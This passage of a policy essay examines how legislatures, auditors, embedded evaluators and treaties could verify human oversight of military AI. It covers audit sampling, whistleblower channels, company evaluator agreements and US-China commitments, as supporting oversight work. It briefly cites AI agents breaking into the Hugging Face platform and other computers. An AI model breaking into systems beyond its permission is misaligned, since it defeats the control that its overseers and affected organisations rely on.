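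The comparison showed that the committee had missed much, but it didn't prove that the members had been captured, because they may not have had the relevant files. Such a comparison also depends on the records surviving. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, so no later inquiry could examine them. A legislature that wants to repeat the British comparison for military AI would have to require the armed forces to start preserving their usage logs now.

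### What a sample of 59 can find

Auditors of approval records can use the same sampling arithmetic as inspectors of a computer cluster. If 5 per cent of the records are defective, an auditor who checks 59 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defect, because the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95^59, or about 0.048.

The result applies only to the assumed rate of defects. If 1 per cent of the records were defective, a sample of the same size would include one only about 45 per cent of the time. An auditor who finds nothing in 59 records therefore has good evidence that fewer than 5 per cent are defective, but can't conclude that none are.

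This calculation also assumes that the records cover every system and that the auditor reports what it finds. Suppose a ministry has 500 AI systems with one approval record each, and 25 of the records are defective. The table shows the results for a sample of 59 records when either assumption fails. The first figure is slightly above 95 per cent because the auditor never draws the same record twice.

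| Situation | Chance that the auditor reports at least one defect |
|---|---|
| The list is complete and the auditor is honest | 96% |
| The ministry leaves 20 of the 25 defective systems off the list | 48% |
| The ministry leaves all 25 off the list | 0 |
| The list is complete, but the auditor reports only a fifth of the defects it sees | 45% |
| The list is complete, but the auditor ignores every defect | 0 |

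A larger sample doesn't help in either case where the chance of detection is zero. The auditor could read every listed record and still learn nothing about the unlisted systems. This is a practical problem in the United States, where GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory left out classified activities.

Auditors can test the ministry's list of AI systems by checking it against other records. They might pick 100 systems from invoices, software licences or cloud-computing bills and look for each one on the list. If 20 were missing, the list would probably omit about a fifth of the ministry's systems. The true share could be higher, since officials who keep a system off the list may also hide the bill for it.

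An auditor can be tested by planting errors in the files it reviews. Suppose there are ten. An honest auditor that overlooks one error in ten would report all ten about 35 per cent of the time. An auditor that also suppresses half of what it finds would report all ten less than once in a thousand tests. An auditor that misses one or two may only be tired or short of staff, so this is weak evidence of capture.

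### Who may hear a secret complaint

If a system appears on no list, overseers may have the best chance of learning about it from an engineer or officer who worked on it. They can lawfully report classified wrongdoing only to certain people, and the rules depend on their employer.

Members of the US armed forces may take complaints to a member of Congress or an inspector general. Employees of defence contractors may take them to either of these, to GAO or to the officials who oversee their contract, among others. But the law for contractors doesn't cover complaints about the intelligence agencies, several of which, including the NSA, are part of the Defense Department.

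A 1998 law gives staff and contractors of those agencies a separate route. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee may also approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head through the inspector general and follow the head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The person in charge of the programme may therefore learn of the complaint before Congress does. None of these routes allows an employee to give secrets to a journalist.

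Retaliation is illegal but seems to be common. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, about a third of the people who thought they had been identified as the source of a report also described threats or reprisals. In 2018, the Daily Beast obtained an unpublished official review of 190 complaints of retaliation at six intelligence agencies. Investigators had ruled for the whistleblower in one, after 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely unfounded, and the figures don't show how many, but a potential whistleblower would not find them encouraging.

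Thomas Drake's experience was worse. As a senior NSA official, he helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate an expensive surveillance project called Trailblazer, and later gave information to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. John Crane, a former senior member of the inspector general's staff, later alleged that his colleagues had helped expose Drake.

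The number of complaints is a poor measure of a whistleblower channel, because a low count could mean either good conduct or fear of reporting. A legislature would learn more by following up with complainants after two or three years to see whether they still had their jobs and clearances, and whether anyone outside the agency had read their complaints.

### Where current proposals stand

Several recent proposals would bring outsiders closer to AI systems. The ones that companies have begun to carry out do not cover military use.

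| Proposal | Position in late November 2026 | Who chooses the examiner | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before the military buys a system | Proposed to Congress | The law would have to settle this | Covered |
| Cleared auditors from outside the department | GAO has some, but no standing programme for military AI is publicly known | Congress, in GAO's case | Covered when Congress asks |
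| Evaluators inside Anthropic | At work since October | Anthropic | Not covered |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Agreements signed on 16 November | OpenAI | Not covered |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Each company | Not mentioned |

**Certification.** The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the military awards a contract. Suppliers would document their tests, representative training data and known failures on a standard form. ARI argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so buyers need to examine its design before then.

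The timing is sensible, and the form would give auditors specific claims to check. But unless someone else repeats the tests, the supplier is only reporting on itself. A model can also change after the contract begins, so every major update would need a new certificate. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for safeguards in the unfinished fiscal 2027 defence bill.

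The Pentagon's existing guidance relies on self-assessment. DoD's *Pathway to AI Readiness* gives teams a list of questions, including whether they are "fully compliant" with current policies, regulations and laws. This may remind a careful team to consult a lawyer, but it won't expose a careless team that answers yes.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has staff with security clearances, but a 2011 directive generally lets intelligence agencies withhold information about their core activities from GAO and leaves oversight of those activities to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI system that analyses intercepted calls could fall under this exception even if the armed forces use its results to choose targets.

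Britain offers some evidence that this kind of oversight can work. In 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose inspectors can visit intelligence agencies, concluded that the domestic agency MI5 had handled some intercepted data unlawfully and subjected it to closer checks. But MI5 had known about the problem for about three years before telling him, and his inspectors had not found it themselves despite their access to secret files. The public learned the details through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty.

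In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do such work, but its point about timing is sound.

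A useful way to test an evaluator's independence is to ask who can stop it from publishing. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could take it into account.

METR's new terms at Anthropic are much better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic has given up its right to block their findings but can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may then describe what it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish,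 so outsiders can't infer much if those evaluators report no bad news.

METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR published both its original and updated reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can see whether its judgement softened after it talked to the company (METR, 2026).

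Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. One of the evaluators it names, the consulting firm Accenture, has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. METR's findings would be easier to trust than Accenture's, though the partnership doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient.

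OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed its choice of Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but argued that their access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which creates a small public record of refusals.

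Goodfire's position is more awkward. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to talk freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

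Anthropic compared its system to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. But supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. METR could reduce the risk of capture by regularly replacing the people it sends, though it would lose some of their experience.

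None of these evaluators can tell the public much about military use. OpenAI's first assessments concern how its models behave during training and inside the company. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the classified version of Claude it supplied. Even if it could see what a ministry does with Claude, the customer-data exception could hide that use. But Congress could borrow the best terms of these agreements by placing security-cleared evaluators inside a military AI programme and letting them publish their conclusions and the number of requests that officials refused.

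President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

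Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also stresses that the commitments are voluntary. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of questions without breaking its promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules. Still, the accounting board's results suggest that a body that inspects the auditors would be useful.

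The text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that gain unintended access to computers, but it doesn't mention military use. A company could meet every commitment in it while supplying a model that an army uses without outside scrutiny.

### What one state can show another

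Governments that want to reassure each other about control of military AI mostly do so by describing themselves, which isn't verification.

The most developed example of self-reporting comes from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include the United States and Russia but not China. In December 1994 its members adopted a Code of Conduct that calls democratic political control of armed forces and intelligence services an "indispensable element of stability and security" and requires legislative approval of defence spending. Each year, governments answer a questionnaire on how they apply the code, including who controls their armed forces and how.

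No inspector checks the answers, although one state may ask another for clarification. Five days after the summit that adopted the code, Russia sent its army into Chechnya without declaring a state of emergency, which would have required the consent of parliament's upper house. Under a separate agreement, the Vienna Document, OSCE members let foreign officers visit to check declared troops and equipment, but they have not been willing to let rivals question a defence committee.

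The questionnaire doesn't specifically cover AI, but it could still be useful there. If a government had to name the committee that examines its AI targeting systems and state how often the committee had seen test results, its own legislators and journalists could contradict a false answer. Peer review could then test some of the answers. Foreign auditors can sometimes inspect an overseer's work, as in 2005, when a team led by Canada's audit office examined how GAO carried out its audits. Rival governments would be much less likely to agree to such inspections, especially for secret programmes.

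Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has researchers assess each country's defence institutions for its Government Defence Integrity Index and other experts review the results, so the index doesn't rely only on what governments report. The 2020 edition covered 86 countries. The assessments cover whether the legislature's defence committee has expertise, whether it examines current policy and whether the ministry acts on the committee's recommendations. These questions resemble the criteria of capacity and power to compel change.

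New Zealand was the only country to receive the top grade in that edition. The index measures the risk of corruption rather than proven corruption, and its researchers have no right to enter secret programmes. It can show that a committee has weak formal powers or is rarely active, but it is less likely to detect an active committee that has privately agreed not to ask difficult questions about AI.

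Statements between the United States and China provide even less to check. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recalls the 2024 statement by Xi Jinping and President Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. That statement gave neither country a right to examine the other's command system, and both would have strong reasons to refuse an inspection, since the details might help an enemy disable the system. It at least commits each leader publicly, so an official who proposed automating the decision to use nuclear weapons would have to argue against the leader's own words.

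In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. After their summit in late September, China's foreign ministry announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models. Exchanging these practices might make both countries safer, but neither would learn whether the other follows them.

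Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A general who ordered an attack by drones that choose their own targets would satisfy the narrower rule but might break the broader one.

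VOA reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without an agreed text, an inspector would have no rule to test compliance against. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

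The incident channel may offer better evidence, because one side can sometimes discover an incident that the other failed to report. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to send a warning. If China traced such a break-in to an American company but had received no warning, it would have reason to doubt the channel.

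Triolo thinks both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Until they do, a missing warning might mean that Washington hid an incident or never heard about one. Officials could also send test alerts at random times and record how long the other side takes to reply. This would check that the channel works without revealing anything about either country's weapons.
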